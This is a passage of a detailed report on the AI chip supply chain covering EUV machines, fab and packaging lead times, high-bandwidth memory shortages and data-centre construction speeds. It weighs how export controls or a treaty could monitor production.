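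The interviewer, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether EUV is less decisive than it looks. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer chip, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the newer B100 performs a little over 1,000 trillion. Part of that threefold gain came from better design, and a 7-nanometer chip could use the same improvements. Older factories might then supply another 50 or 100 gigawatts of chips.

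Dylan Patel replied that speed on a single chip is the wrong comparison because large models run on many chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spread one of its models over 160 chips. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip but about one terabyte a second between chips, so a manufacturing process that fits less onto each chip loses time whenever data moves between chips. He cited a 20-fold difference between two Nvidia generations, Hopper and Blackwell, when they run certain models at high speed.

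That example is weaker than it sounds because, as Patel says, Hopper and Blackwell come from the same process generation. The 20-fold gain must therefore come from design and networking, and a chipmaker with DUV machines could copy some of it. Huawei has already put two processors in one package to make up for its older process. Patel accepts that some improvements would carry over, and that buyers might turn to 7-nanometer chips if they needed computing capacity badly enough. His case is stronger for Rubin, because he says a 7-nanometer chip could not reproduce some of its features at all.

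A rule that controls EUV machines makes a rival's chips scarcer and less efficient but does not prevent the rival from making them. A treaty to limit all production of AI chips would also have to count immersion DUV machines. That would be much harder because ASML alone can make around 130 a year, plans to add 30 percent in 2027, and now has some competition in the Chinese market.

### Whether "decade-scale" is the right description

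The phrase fits ASML's monopoly only if that means a monopoly on machines for volume production. ASML's machines have printed commercial chips since 2019, and a competitor with comparable output looks unlikely before the mid-2030s. A monopoly on working machines of any kind could end around 2030. The phrase is wrong about output, since ASML can increase production by 30 percent in a year and owners can speed up the machines they have.

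An export ban can therefore rely on EUV for much longer than a production cap can rely on any fixed number of machines. But if states signed a treaty at the end of 2026 and it took as long to enter into force as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, the ban would start in early 2031, by which time China may have printed its first EUV chips. For a few years after that, China could make some advanced chips but not many. A treaty that included China would depend much less on the monopoly on EUV machines. Inspectors would need to know where every machine is and how fast it runs, and they could keep tracking the machines after a second company began selling them.

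## Building and equipping leading-edge chip factories

An EUV machine can make chips only inside a fab, which keeps out dust and vibration and holds the many other tools needed to process a wafer. A big new fab may have 40,000 square meters of cleanroom and 2,000 tools, according to figures in the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest from Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the construction company Exyte. He puts the total investment at more than $20 billion, of which only $4 billion to $6 billion is for the building.

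### From permits to full output

A chipmaker first needs a large, stable site with plenty of water and power. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) cites estimates that a modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day, and that the most advanced ones use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. US permits for a large fab can take 12 to 18 months, according to a 2017 report by presidential advisers cited in *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, from the think tank CSIS. Full federal environmental reviews took an average of 4.5 years between 2013 and 2018, but Congress has since exempted some fabs from federal environmental assessments.

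Builders then put up the shell that will house the equipment. This takes a year or more, Will Hunt, then an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated in 2021. Inside the shell, they fit the pipes, wiring and air handling that the cleanroom needs. Before any production tool arrives, the chipmaker checks that temperature, pressure and humidity are stable (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*). Published estimates rarely list the cleanroom's construction time separately, but Exyte's construction times of 13 to 24 months seem to include it.

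Hunt allows another year to install the tools and qualify them, which means showing that they work to specification. Many tools take only hours or days to install, but an EUV machine takes months. Installing 2,000 tools with about 50 connections each means making about 100,000 connections. The chipmaker also has to show that the whole line produces working chips consistently, and customers have to test their own designs on it.

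In the last stage, the yield ramp, engineers find and remove the causes of defects while the fab processes more and more wafers. Hunt estimates that this stage takes three months or more, counting to volume production, when the fab begins making chips for sale in quantity. TSMC's C.C. Wei says it takes one to two years, but he seems to be counting to full output.

Several of these stages overlap. In Exyte's US schedule, permits and design take up to 20 months, but construction starts in month 14. A chipmaker can also run test wafers on one complete set of tools while it installs more, so qualification and the early ramp overlap with installation.

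These lead times assume that the company already has a manufacturing process to put in the fab. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's Wei said that developing a new process such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years.

### Exyte's figures and the historical record

Exyte's comparison is the source of the common claim that a fab takes twice as long to build in the United States as in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives the breakdown by region. The last column of the table shows VerWey's averages for 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, converted from days to months.

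| Region | Exyte: months before construction starts | Exyte: months of construction | Exyte: total | VerWey: months from construction start to production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 | 24 (all the Americas) |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 | 23 (with the Middle East) |
| Southeast Asia | 7 | 16 | 23 | 26 |
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 | 21 |

The two sets of figures cover different periods. Exyte counts from permits and design until the fab can start processing wafers. VerWey counts from the start of construction to the start of production, which excludes permits but includes installing tools. Exyte's 13 months of construction in Taiwan leave little time for installing 2,000 tools, so its total probably runs only until the building is ready for them.

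Exyte has worked on nearly 300 fabs in 30 years, so it should know how long they take. But it also sells construction services, and Blaschitz used the comparison to recommend planning fabs with detailed digital models, which he said would reveal problems before construction. His example of Taiwanese speed was one fab, whose owner he did not name. VerWey's data are broader, but they mix small, old fabs with large, new ones and exclude expansions of existing sites, which are common at TSMC and Samsung. The sources also differ on Southeast Asia, which is nearly as fast as Taiwan in Exyte's figures and the slowest region in VerWey's.

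They agree better on the gap between the United States and Taiwan. VerWey's 30-year average hides a slowdown in the United States, where the time from construction start to production rose from 22 months in the 1990s to 30 in the 2010s. Taiwan averaged 21 months in the 2010s. That is a gap of nine months, close to Exyte's 11 for construction alone. Adding Exyte's months before construction to VerWey's averages for the 2010s gives a rough total from first design to first production:

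- Taiwan: 6 + 21 = 27 months
- United States: 14 + 30 = 44 months

If ramping up production takes the one to two years Wei gives, a factory in Taiwan reaches full output about three to four years after design begins, and one in the United States after about five to six years.

A country cut off from foreign builders would lose little time on the buildings. China completed 95 new fabs in the 2010s, taking 22 months on average. How long it would take to replace a leading-edge fab therefore depends mainly on the tools, especially those for lithography, and on learning to run them.

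### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's Phoenix site shows how these stages have gone for a leading-edge fab in a new country. Most dates in the table come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

| Fab | Process | Construction | Tools | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 nm | Began in 2021 | Installed | Planned for 2024, put back to 2025, began in late 2024 |
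| 2 | 3 nm | Building finished in April 2025 | Installation under way in October 2026 | Planned for 2028, now the third quarter of 2027 |
| 3 | 2 nm and A16 | Began in 2025 | Planned from September 2027 | Planned by the end of the decade |
| 4 | 2 nm and A16 | Site preparation in July 2026 | No date | No date |
| 5 | More advanced, not named | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026 | No date | No date |

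TSMC announced the first fab in 2020 and, according to Borecraft's *TSMC's Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026), broke ground in 2021. Volume production began more than four years after the announcement and more than three years after the groundbreaking, even though TSMC was already running a closely related process in Taiwan. TrendForce, a market research firm, found that this fab was a year behind schedule and that Intel's fab in Ohio and Samsung's in Texas were also late. TSMC later made up most of its delay.

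By contrast, TSMC moved up volume production at the second fab in January 2026, from 2028 to the second half of 2027, because its US customers wanted chips sooner, as Focus Taiwan (2026) reported. By October, Wei expected production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026).

But the building had been finished since April 2025, according to the Arizona Technology Council. If the new schedule holds, production will start 27 to 29 months after the building was completed. Chen reported in July that tools would start to arrive in the fourth quarter of 2026, so by then the fab will have stood without most of its production equipment for more than a year. Volume production would follow about a year after the first tools arrive, in line with Hunt's estimate. An inspector who saw the finished building in 2025 could not have told whether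 it would make chips in 2026 or 2028.

The later phases are even less certain. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, but when analysts asked for a timetable for the latest $100 billion, Wei said he had no firm schedule and that the timing would depend on the market and customers.

### More AI chips before a new fab opens

Chipmakers can shorten lead times by building factory shells before they need them. By Exyte's figures, the building accounts for at most 30 percent of the investment, so a company can delay the much larger spending on tools until demand is clear. Once it orders the tools, the remaining lead time is closer to one or two years than to four, depending on how long they take to arrive.

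Chipmakers can also convert older lines, since many of the tools for one process work for the next. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company was converting 5-nanometer tools in Tainan to make 3-nanometer chips and sharing capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer processes. It also plans to close two old fabs that use small wafers and use the space for leading-edge work. The 3-nanometer process's share of wafer revenue rose from 25 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 30 percent in the second. Because total revenue also grew, 3-nanometer revenue rose by roughly a third in three months, before any of the new 3-nanometer fabs had opened. Higher prices and better productivity may explain part of the increase.

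The quickest way to make more AI chips is to switch existing production lines from other chips. TSMC makes both phone and AI chips with its 3-nanometer process, and its first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometer chips for both Apple and Nvidia. If a fab reassigns a phone maker's wafer capacity to an AI chip designer whose product is already in production, the first extra AI chips are ready in a few months, the time it takes to process a wafer.

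TSMC does not publish how many of its wafers go to AI chips. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Romeo Dean (2025) estimate that AI would bring in about $30 billion of TSMC's expected $110 billion in revenue for 2025, or 27 percent. Smartphones made up 22 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose, then, that 30 of every 100 wafers are for AI chips and 22 are for phones, and that TSMC moves half of the phone wafers to AI:

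- Wafers moved: 22 ÷ 2 = 11
- AI wafers afterward: 30 + 11 = 41
- Increase in AI output: 41 ÷ 30 ≈ 1.37, or 37 percent

If AI already took 60 of the 100 wafers, the same move would add only 18 percent. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of wafer use, and some phone chips come from older lines that are less useful for AI. Still, the amounts are large. Dylan Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI chips requires 55,000 3-nanometer wafers. At that rate, moving 10,000 wafers a month to AI would supply processors for about 2.2 gigawatts a year, if memory makers and packaging plants could keep up.

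TSMC had not made much use of this reserve by mid-2026. Between the first and second quarters, its revenue from smartphones fell by about $0.5 billion, while revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and server processors, rose by about $4.6 billion, so most of that growth must have come from other sources. Wei also said that TSMC does not play favorites among its customers, so a large shift may have to wait until phone makers order less. Rising memory prices were already weakening demand for cheaper phones. Once the phone wafers have all been reallocated, AI output can grow only through better productivity, conversions and new fabs.

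### What a rule could attach to

A declared list of leading-edge fabs would be the easiest rule to set up. The industry association SEMI already sells a quarterly dataset of the world's fabs that gives each fab's location, volume, technical capabilities and planned expansions. The OECD has used this dataset in its analysis.

It would be safer to list every fab that runs a 7-nanometer or newer process, which is how TSMC defines advanced technology, than to list only those that run the newest process. Fabs last much longer than the processes inside them, so a rule that covered only 3-nanometer fabs would miss a 5-nanometer fab until its owner converted it, and by then the new chips might already be on sale. Governments would also have to add research sites, which LaPedus reports in *Which Chipmakers Are Building New Fabs in '25?* are excluded from SEMI's forecast of new fabs. A secret national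 project might well begin at such a site.

Requiring owners to give notice of new construction would add warning time, but how much depends on when they must give it. In the earlier example, inspectors need 3 months to notice a project and the responsible body needs 12 to decide. A Taiwanese fab that takes 21 months from construction start to production leaves 21 − 3 − 12 = 6 months of warning. If the owner had to give notice when design began, 27 months before production, there would be no detection delay, and the warning time would be 27 − 12 = 15 months. If a fab's shell is already standing, only the final year of tool installation and qualification remains, which leaves 12 − 3 − 12 = −3 months. Owners should therefore also have to give notice when they order tools for an empty building. Some notices would be false alarms, because companies often delay fabs and sometimes cancel them.

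Inspectors could not tell from the list or the notices that a fab had switched from phone chips to AI chips. Chipmakers would also have to declare how many wafers they process for each chip design, because the total number of wafers stays the same when the product changes. They have these numbers, since TSMC decides with its customers how to divide wafers among types of processor, but they treat capacity as a commercial secret. TSMC, for example, has not disclosed the capacity of its newest 3-nanometer fab in Tainan.

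Chipmakers can also declare their output more reliably by chip design than by final use. Wei told analysts that TSMC cannot tell which of the server processors it makes will go into AI systems. TSMC does know which wafers carry a design for a dedicated AI chip, and inspectors could check its count of those wafers against the number of chips that packaging plants receive. A treaty that limits the production of AI chips would need such a count, because a chipmaker could otherwise exceed the limit without building anything new.

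## Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory

A packaging plant has to join a processor die, the rectangle of silicon cut from a wafer, to its memory before the die can run a large model. Since 2023, shortages of packaging and then of memory have limited the world's output of AI chips.

### How the parts come together

A processor that is waiting for data does no work, so designers want the fastest possible path to memory. The speed of that path is the number of data lines multiplied by the speed of each. HBM3E, the generation that earned most HBM revenue in mid-2026, has 1,024 lines per stack, each carrying at least 9.2 billion bits a second, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026):

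1,024 × 9.2 billion ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 1.2 trillion bytes a second

An ordinary memory module has 64 data lines, but several HBM stacks together need thousands. A circuit board has no room for that many, so CoWoS uses a layer of silicon wiring called an interposer.

The name CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is roughly the order of the work:

1. A fab makes a wafer of interposers, with copper wiring on top and copper-filled holes running down into the silicon. The wires are much wider than those in a modern processor, so older lithography machines can print them.
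2. The packager solders tested processor dies and HBM stacks onto the interposers through thousands of tiny bumps, then fills the gaps with resin.
3. It grinds the back of the wafer until the copper in the holes is exposed.
4. It cuts the wafer into units and mounts each on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects the chip to the server.

A mistake in the last packaging steps can ruin a good processor and all its memory. Large interposers are also hard to make because they are bigger than a lithography machine's exposure area (26 by 33 millimeters, called one reticle). In CoWoS-L, a newer version of CoWoS, small silicon bridges carry the dense wiring between neighboring dies, so the interposer need not be a single large piece of silicon. TSMC put a 3.5-reticle CoWoS-L package into production in 2024.

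The dies in an HBM stack are dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory in every computer. The memory maker etches holes into each die, about 3,000 in the HBM3E of the Chinese company CXMT, and fills them with copper. Then it fixes the wafer to a carrier and grinds down the back until the copper shows, thinning the wafer from about 775 micrometers to 50 or less. Finally, it stacks 8, 12 or 16 dies on a base die that exchanges data with the processor, joins them with bumps and fills the gaps.

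The industry standard for the latest generation, HBM4, limits the stack's height to about 775 micrometers. That leaves about 60 micrometers per die, including bumps, for 12 memory dies and a base die, or about 46 for 16 memory dies and a base die. Dies this thin warp and crack easily. Taller stacks are also more likely to fail, since one bad layer can spoil the stack. If each layer succeeds 99 percent of the time, 89 percent of 12-layer stacks work (0.99^12) and 85 percent of 16-layer stacks do.

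### TSMC's packaging capacity

TSMC's CoWoS business was small when demand for AI chips surged in 2023, and the company could not expand it fast enough. In October 2024 TSMC said that capacity was doubling that year and would double again in 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024). The 2023 figure in the table is an inference from that statement. The figures for 2024 to 2027 come from equipment makers, through the Taiwanese newspaper DIGITIMES and 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). The last figure is from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

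| Year | CoWoS wafers per month | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 15,000 (inferred) | – |
| 2024 | Just over 30,000 | About 2 |
| 2025 | 70,000 | About 2.3 |
| 2026 (year end) | Over 130,000 | About 1.9 |
| 2027 (target) | At least 200,000 | About 1.5 |
| 2028 (plan) | 260,000 | About 1.3 |

Capacity has grown almost ninefold in three years. The original plan for the end of 2026 was 110,000 wafers, which TSMC beat by nearly a fifth. Some in the market expect it to reach 240,000 to 260,000 wafers one year earlier than planned. By comparison, ASML's output of EUV machines should rise by about a third in 2026.

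Growth in wafers per month overstates growth in the number of chips, because packages are getting bigger. A wafer holds about 16 square packages of 3.5 reticles each, or about 12 of 5 reticles, a size TSMC now makes in volume. A cap on CoWoS wafers would therefore allow fewer chips each time designers moved to a larger package, though each chip would be more powerful.

Packaging capacity grows quickly because the tools arrive quickly and cost little compared with those of a leading-edge fab. Suppliers need at least seven to nine months from order to delivery. With installation and testing, a new line in an existing building takes about a year. An average Taiwanese fab takes 21 months, plus one or two years to reach full output. TSMC's newest 3-nanometer project in Tainan fits that pattern. *台积电法说会*, by 张, reports that the company announced the project in October 2026 and plans volume production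 in the first half of 2028. New packaging buildings take longer than new lines, but packagers can convert old buildings. TSMC bought a display factory in Tainan for this purpose in August 2024.

Money is not a major obstacle to expanding advanced packaging either. It brought in only a little over 10 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, but TSMC's customers could not sell their most valuable chips without it, so everyone involved had good reason to pay for more.

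Inspectors face the same problem with a new packaging line as with an empty fab shell. The line has a lead time of only a year, so it could be running before anyone has decided how to respond.

### Why packaging is still tight

TSMC predicted in 2024 that CoWoS would stay in short supply until 2025, with some relief possible in 2026 (Longport's *TSMC Conference Call*). Epoch AI finds that the relief came in 2025. But in July 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei still called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026) reports that in September TSMC was short of CoWoS, 3-nanometer wafers and 2-nanometer wafers.

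These accounts are compatible, because a supplier is "tight" whenever it can sell everything it makes, and during a boom that is true of nearly every supplier. Total output depends on the scarcest input, which was packaging until early 2025. In January 2026 TSMC's managers named wafers as the main bottleneck for AI, while Epoch AI points to memory. TSMC does not make HBM and was answering a question about electricity, so its answer is weak evidence about memory.

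### Memory makers and the shortage of 2026

SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

HBM competes with ordinary memory for wafers. Micron told investors in 2024 that a gigabyte of HBM3E takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5, the standard memory in PCs and servers. HBM needs more area because its copper-filled holes take up space and more of its dies fail. When a company moves wafers from DDR5 to HBM, it loses about three gigabytes of DDR5 for every gigabyte of HBM it gains. That trade is a large part of why a boom in AI chips made memory for phones and laptops scarce in 2026.

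By August the three major memory makers had allocated all their DRAM and HBM for 2027, according to 鲍 in *存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄*. Buyers typically got 60 to 70 percent of what they had asked for, and large customers signed three- to five-year contracts. In October SK Hynix said that requests for HBM were more than twice what it could supply and that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029. It expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

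SK hynix's claim that its memory is sold out through 2029 is weaker than it sounds, because the company counts demand still under negotiation (Nexithon Technologies, *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029*, 2026). Its signed long-term contracts, with 14 customers, cover a little more than half of planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK hynix is also negotiating prices, which gives it an interest in telling buyers that supply will stay short.

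Past memory shortages have ended in gluts. SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, and in the third quarter of 2026 alone it made a profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion. Profits that large pay for many new factories. The long contracts may make the next downturn milder, but they also give manufacturers the confidence to build.

New memory capacity still takes longer than new packaging, because it needs a fab as well as stacking equipment. SK Hynix started building its M15X fab in Cheongju, South Korea, in April 2024 and opened the cleanroom 18 months later, in October 2025, but still had to install tools and ramp up production. Micron broke ground in Idaho in September 2022 and by late 2025 expected the first wafers in mid-2027, though not all of those five years were building time, because it cut spending during the 2023 slump. Packaging is also slow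 when a company begins with an empty site in a new country. SK Hynix's HBM packaging plant in Indiana, announced in April 2024, had a planned start in the second half of 2028. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, and SK Hynix expects it to last until 2030. Both are plausible given these dates, and they differ mostly because they assume different demand.

Makers can add HBM sooner by converting DRAM lines, which requires extra tools for etching holes, grinding and stacking. But the supply of DRAM lines left to convert is shrinking. The chairman of Adata, which buys memory chips and builds modules from them, says HBM and AI servers will take about 70 percent of DRAM capacity. If they also took half of the remaining 30 percent, the supply for AI would grow by only 21 percent (15 ÷ 70).

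Chip designers can also accept slower memory. Nvidia cut the HBM4 speed for its Vera Rubin system by 13 percent, which let more of the available memory qualify.

### Other ways to package a chip

Intel's alternative to CoWoS, EMIB, replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges inside the substrate where two dies meet, which takes far less silicon. Contract packagers such as Amkor offer methods closer to TSMC's, and AsiaAI.FYI names Amkor and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC among the firms that customers are turning to. When asked about Intel's newer version, EMIB-T, TSMC's managers said packaging was in such short supply that competitors would help TSMC sell more wafers (Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*).

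TSMC still leads in yield and package size. Its CoWoS yields exceed 98 percent, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). Wei believes no other company can yet mass-produce a 5-reticle package, although he is not a neutral judge of Intel. A newcomer that ruins one package in ten also loses the expensive processors and memory inside it, so designers will give it their simpler chips first.

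The next step is to replace the round wafer with a rectangular panel. TSMC is working on packages with the area of 14 reticles, and a square package of that size would be 110 millimeters on a side. At most three fit on a 300-millimeter wafer, leaving about half of it unused. Panels waste less space at the edges. TSMC is speeding up work on its panel technology, CoPoS (Chen 2026, *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS*), and makers of displays and circuit boards already handle large panels. A list of packaging plants that covered only CoWoS wafer lines would miss chips packaged on panels.

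China already has experience with chip packaging. JCET is one of the world's largest contract packagers, Tongfu has packaged AMD's processors for years, and Huawei sells AI chips with two processors in one package. Making the interposer doesn't require an EUV machine. Chinese firms may struggle to match TSMC's largest packages or its yields, but the chip designers who reported supply problems in late 2026 complained about memory.

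### CXMT's progress toward HBM

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, had 10 percent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. It began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, started trial production in August 2026 and has sent samples to several Chinese AI chip designers. In late October a person familiar with its plans told Reuters to expect limited production within two months. Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

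The main problem is yield. Two people told Reuters that 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's output is usable, against around 70 percent at SK Hynix. HardverFokusz.hu gives yields of 30 percent for making the dies and 70 percent for the later steps, or 21 percent overall, which is near the low end of Reuters' range. If that split is right, CXMT stacks its eight layers fairly well, succeeding about 96 percent of the time per layer (0.96^8 ≈ 0.7), but loses far more output in making the dies, where US controls on chipmaking tools hurt it most.

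Low yields raise the cost of HBM but don't prevent its production. CXMT needs 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of good stacks. Dylan Patel estimates that the memory for one gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 170,000 wafers, so at its yields CXMT would need 400,000 to 600,000. If it set aside 30,000 wafers a month, it could supply memory for 0.6 to 0.9 gigawatts of chips a year. The true figure would be lower because CXMT's older process fits less memory on each wafer, but it would still be several times the power of a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

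For now, China is very short of HBM. Since the United States restricted exports in December 2024, Chinese chipmakers have paid several times the normal price through unofficial channels, and Huawei and three other designers recently raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent. No Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. However, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming a source, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of China's supply is domestic.

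SK Hynix began volume production of HBM3E in March 2024. If CXMT does the same in 2027, it will be about three years behind by product name but about five years behind by performance, because in tests its HBM3E came closer to SK Hynix's HBM3, which dates from 2022. With the same lag of three to five years, China would have HBM4 between 2029 and 2031.

EUV controls may not delay it much further. Micron made both its HBM3E and its first HBM4 with a DRAM process that uses no EUV, so a company with only DUV machines can in principle make HBM4 too. Later generations will probably be harder to make without EUV, since all three leading makers now use it for their newest DRAM.

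### Which chokepoint lasts longer

HBM is harder to replace than CoWoS packaging. A country with a packaging industry could build a lower-quality substitute for CoWoS in perhaps one to three years. Replacing HBM takes three to five years even for a country that already has a large DRAM maker, and much longer for one that does not. Both are far easier to replace than EUV machines, which China is unlikely to produce in volume before the mid-2030s.

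Chip designers can avoid HBM, though. Cerebras and Groq have built AI chips that keep their working data in memory on the processor, and other chips use the cheaper memory found in graphics cards. These designs have less memory or slower memory than chips with HBM, and the largest training runs still use HBM. Those limits are often acceptable for running trained models, so an HBM ban would restrict inference less than training.

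A treaty signed now might enter into force in early 2031. By then, an export ban on HBM would probably deny China only the newest generation, and a ban on packaging services would deny it very little. Governments that want to slow a rival by restricting HBM or packaging therefore have to use national rules.

Inspectors who only want to count chips could rely on packaging and memory for longer, because counting does not require a monopoly. Each Rubin chip has eight HBM stacks. If memory makers report shipping 8 million stacks in a year and packagers report making 900,000 Rubin chips, 800,000 stacks are missing, enough for 100,000 more chips. At a packaging yield of 98 percent, breakage would explain only about 150,000 of the missing stacks. The check would be much weaker at a plant that ruined a fifth of its packages, because its owner could report hidden chips as scrap. Inspectors would then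 have to see the scrap.

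## Construction times of AI data centers

AI chips need data centers to power and cool them, and companies can build a data center much faster than a fab. Published lead times for data centers range from four months to more than three years. Much of this variation depends on whether the site already had a building and on what each source counts as the start and finish.

### From cleared land to a working cluster

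OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has eight nearly identical buildings, each with about 103 megawatts of IT power, which makes its progress easy to follow. Crews began clearing land for the first two on May 31, 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. After clearing a site, builders lay foundations, put up the frame and close the roof. They place cooling units and power equipment around the building while electricians and pipefitters work inside. Technicians then install the racks, connect them to each other and test the whole system. Microsoft had more than 3,000 construction workers on site at the peak of work on its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, according to Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin*.

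The first racks reached Abilene in June 2025, when the interior of Building 1 still needed about three months of work. By September 26, almost 16 months after clearing began, Building 1 was fully operational, with about 50,000 Nvidia chips. That day, Building 4 had a roof but no working computers, Building 3 had some of its cooling units, and the larger of the site's two substations was unfinished. Each building needs a roof before its chips can go in, but almost everything across a site can be done in parallel. At 16 months each, eight buildings built one after another would have taken more than ten years. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started operating around November 1, 2026, 29 months after clearing began.

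Prefabrication shortens some of these steps. At its Prometheus site in Ohio, Meta houses part of its computing equipment in tents with aluminum frames and weatherproof fabric (Data Center Frontier, *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy*). The tents use factory-made power and cooling modules and have no backup diesel generators (Data Centre Magazine, 2026). Crews began clearing land for the northern group of tents in June 2025, and one tent had its roof by mid-October. But at the end of August 2026, the northern tents were complete but idle, waiting for gas power plants, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. The first six were estimated to start operating on November 30, 18 months after clearing began, which is longer than Abilene's first conventional building took.

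### How Epoch AI measures a build

To study build speeds, Epoch AI dated three milestones at each of several large US sites. Construction starts with the first visible clearing or building work. Epoch AI counts a site as first operational when there is evidence of a live electrical load, or of a finished building with cooling and power equipment. The last milestone is reaching 1 gigawatt of facility power, which can happen long before the whole campus is complete.

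The dates come from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, none of which reliably shows when the computers start running. Epoch AI therefore assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time for interior work, racks and networking. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence of both. Some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power, and others when the computers come online.

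Power estimates also have wide margins of error. Epoch AI often infers a site's power from the number and size of its cooling units, and judging by manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the modeled figure. In practice the errors have been smaller, and Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 1,000 megawatts would then probably have between 710 and 1,400, so the estimated date on which it passed a gigawatt could be wrong by several months.

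The main finding of Epoch AI (2025), published in November 2025, was that gigawatt-scale data centers can be built in two years or less. This was a forecast, because no site had reached a gigawatt by then. Epoch AI gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years for build times and named five sites that would probably pass 1 gigawatt of facility power during 2026.

The table compares those forecasts with later estimates from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Colossus 2* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, and from the pages on Abilene and Prometheus. These pages give IT power, which the table converts to facility power using Epoch AI's usual multipliers or, for Abilene, its figure of 147 megawatts per building.

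| Site | Clearing began | Forecast for 1 GW | Estimated date of 1 GW | Months from clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 25.5 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 15.5 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | March 2026 (borderline) | Still below, at about 760 MW | – |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | May 2026 | Still below, at about 810 MW | – |
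| Abilene | May 2024 | July 2026 | November 2026 | 29 |

All five forecasts were too early. Three sites passed a gigawatt two to four months late, and only Colossus 2 did so within two years of site clearing. Fairwater Atlanta missed its forecast because Microsoft's part of the site was smaller than forecast, and Epoch AI now lists it as complete. Even forecasts made only a few months ahead were too early. In April 2026, Epoch AI still expected in *OpenAI Stargate* that Abilene would be finished in the third quarter.

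Forecasts for later phases were less reliable. Epoch AI had expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in March 2026 and the whole site by September 2027. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* reports that the first building came online in April, although Microsoft did not confirm that it was operational until June 23 (Oladimeji, 2026). Microsoft has since redesigned the later phases, and the estimate for the whole site is now May 2028. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is slower still. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing there to December 2024 and expects the first phase in January 2028, about three years later.

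The 2026 evidence suggests that a gigawatt site takes 15 to 29 months to build when construction goes well. This is close to the original finding, but the sample includes only three projects, all successful.

### Colossus 1 and the 122 days

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, is the source of the best-known figure for a fast build. In xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company says it built Colossus 1 in Memphis in 122 days, after others had told it to expect 24 months, and then doubled it to 200,000 chips in 92 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* roughly supports the first figure. It dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared on the site, and the first 100,000 H100-equivalents to September 2, 131 days later.

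The 122 days exclude choosing the site, ordering the chips and constructing a building, because xAI moved into a former Electrolux factory. The permanent power supply was not ready after 122 days, and xAI relied partly on gas turbines in the meantime. The site's second substation was almost connected in March 2025. Its third looked complete that September, but images did not show it connected to the building until February 2026. The claim that xAI doubled the number of chips in 92 days is weaker. xAI's own timeline shows 276 days from groundbreaking to 200,000 chips, but 122 and 92 add up to only 214. By Epoch AI's dates, the doubling took 168 days.

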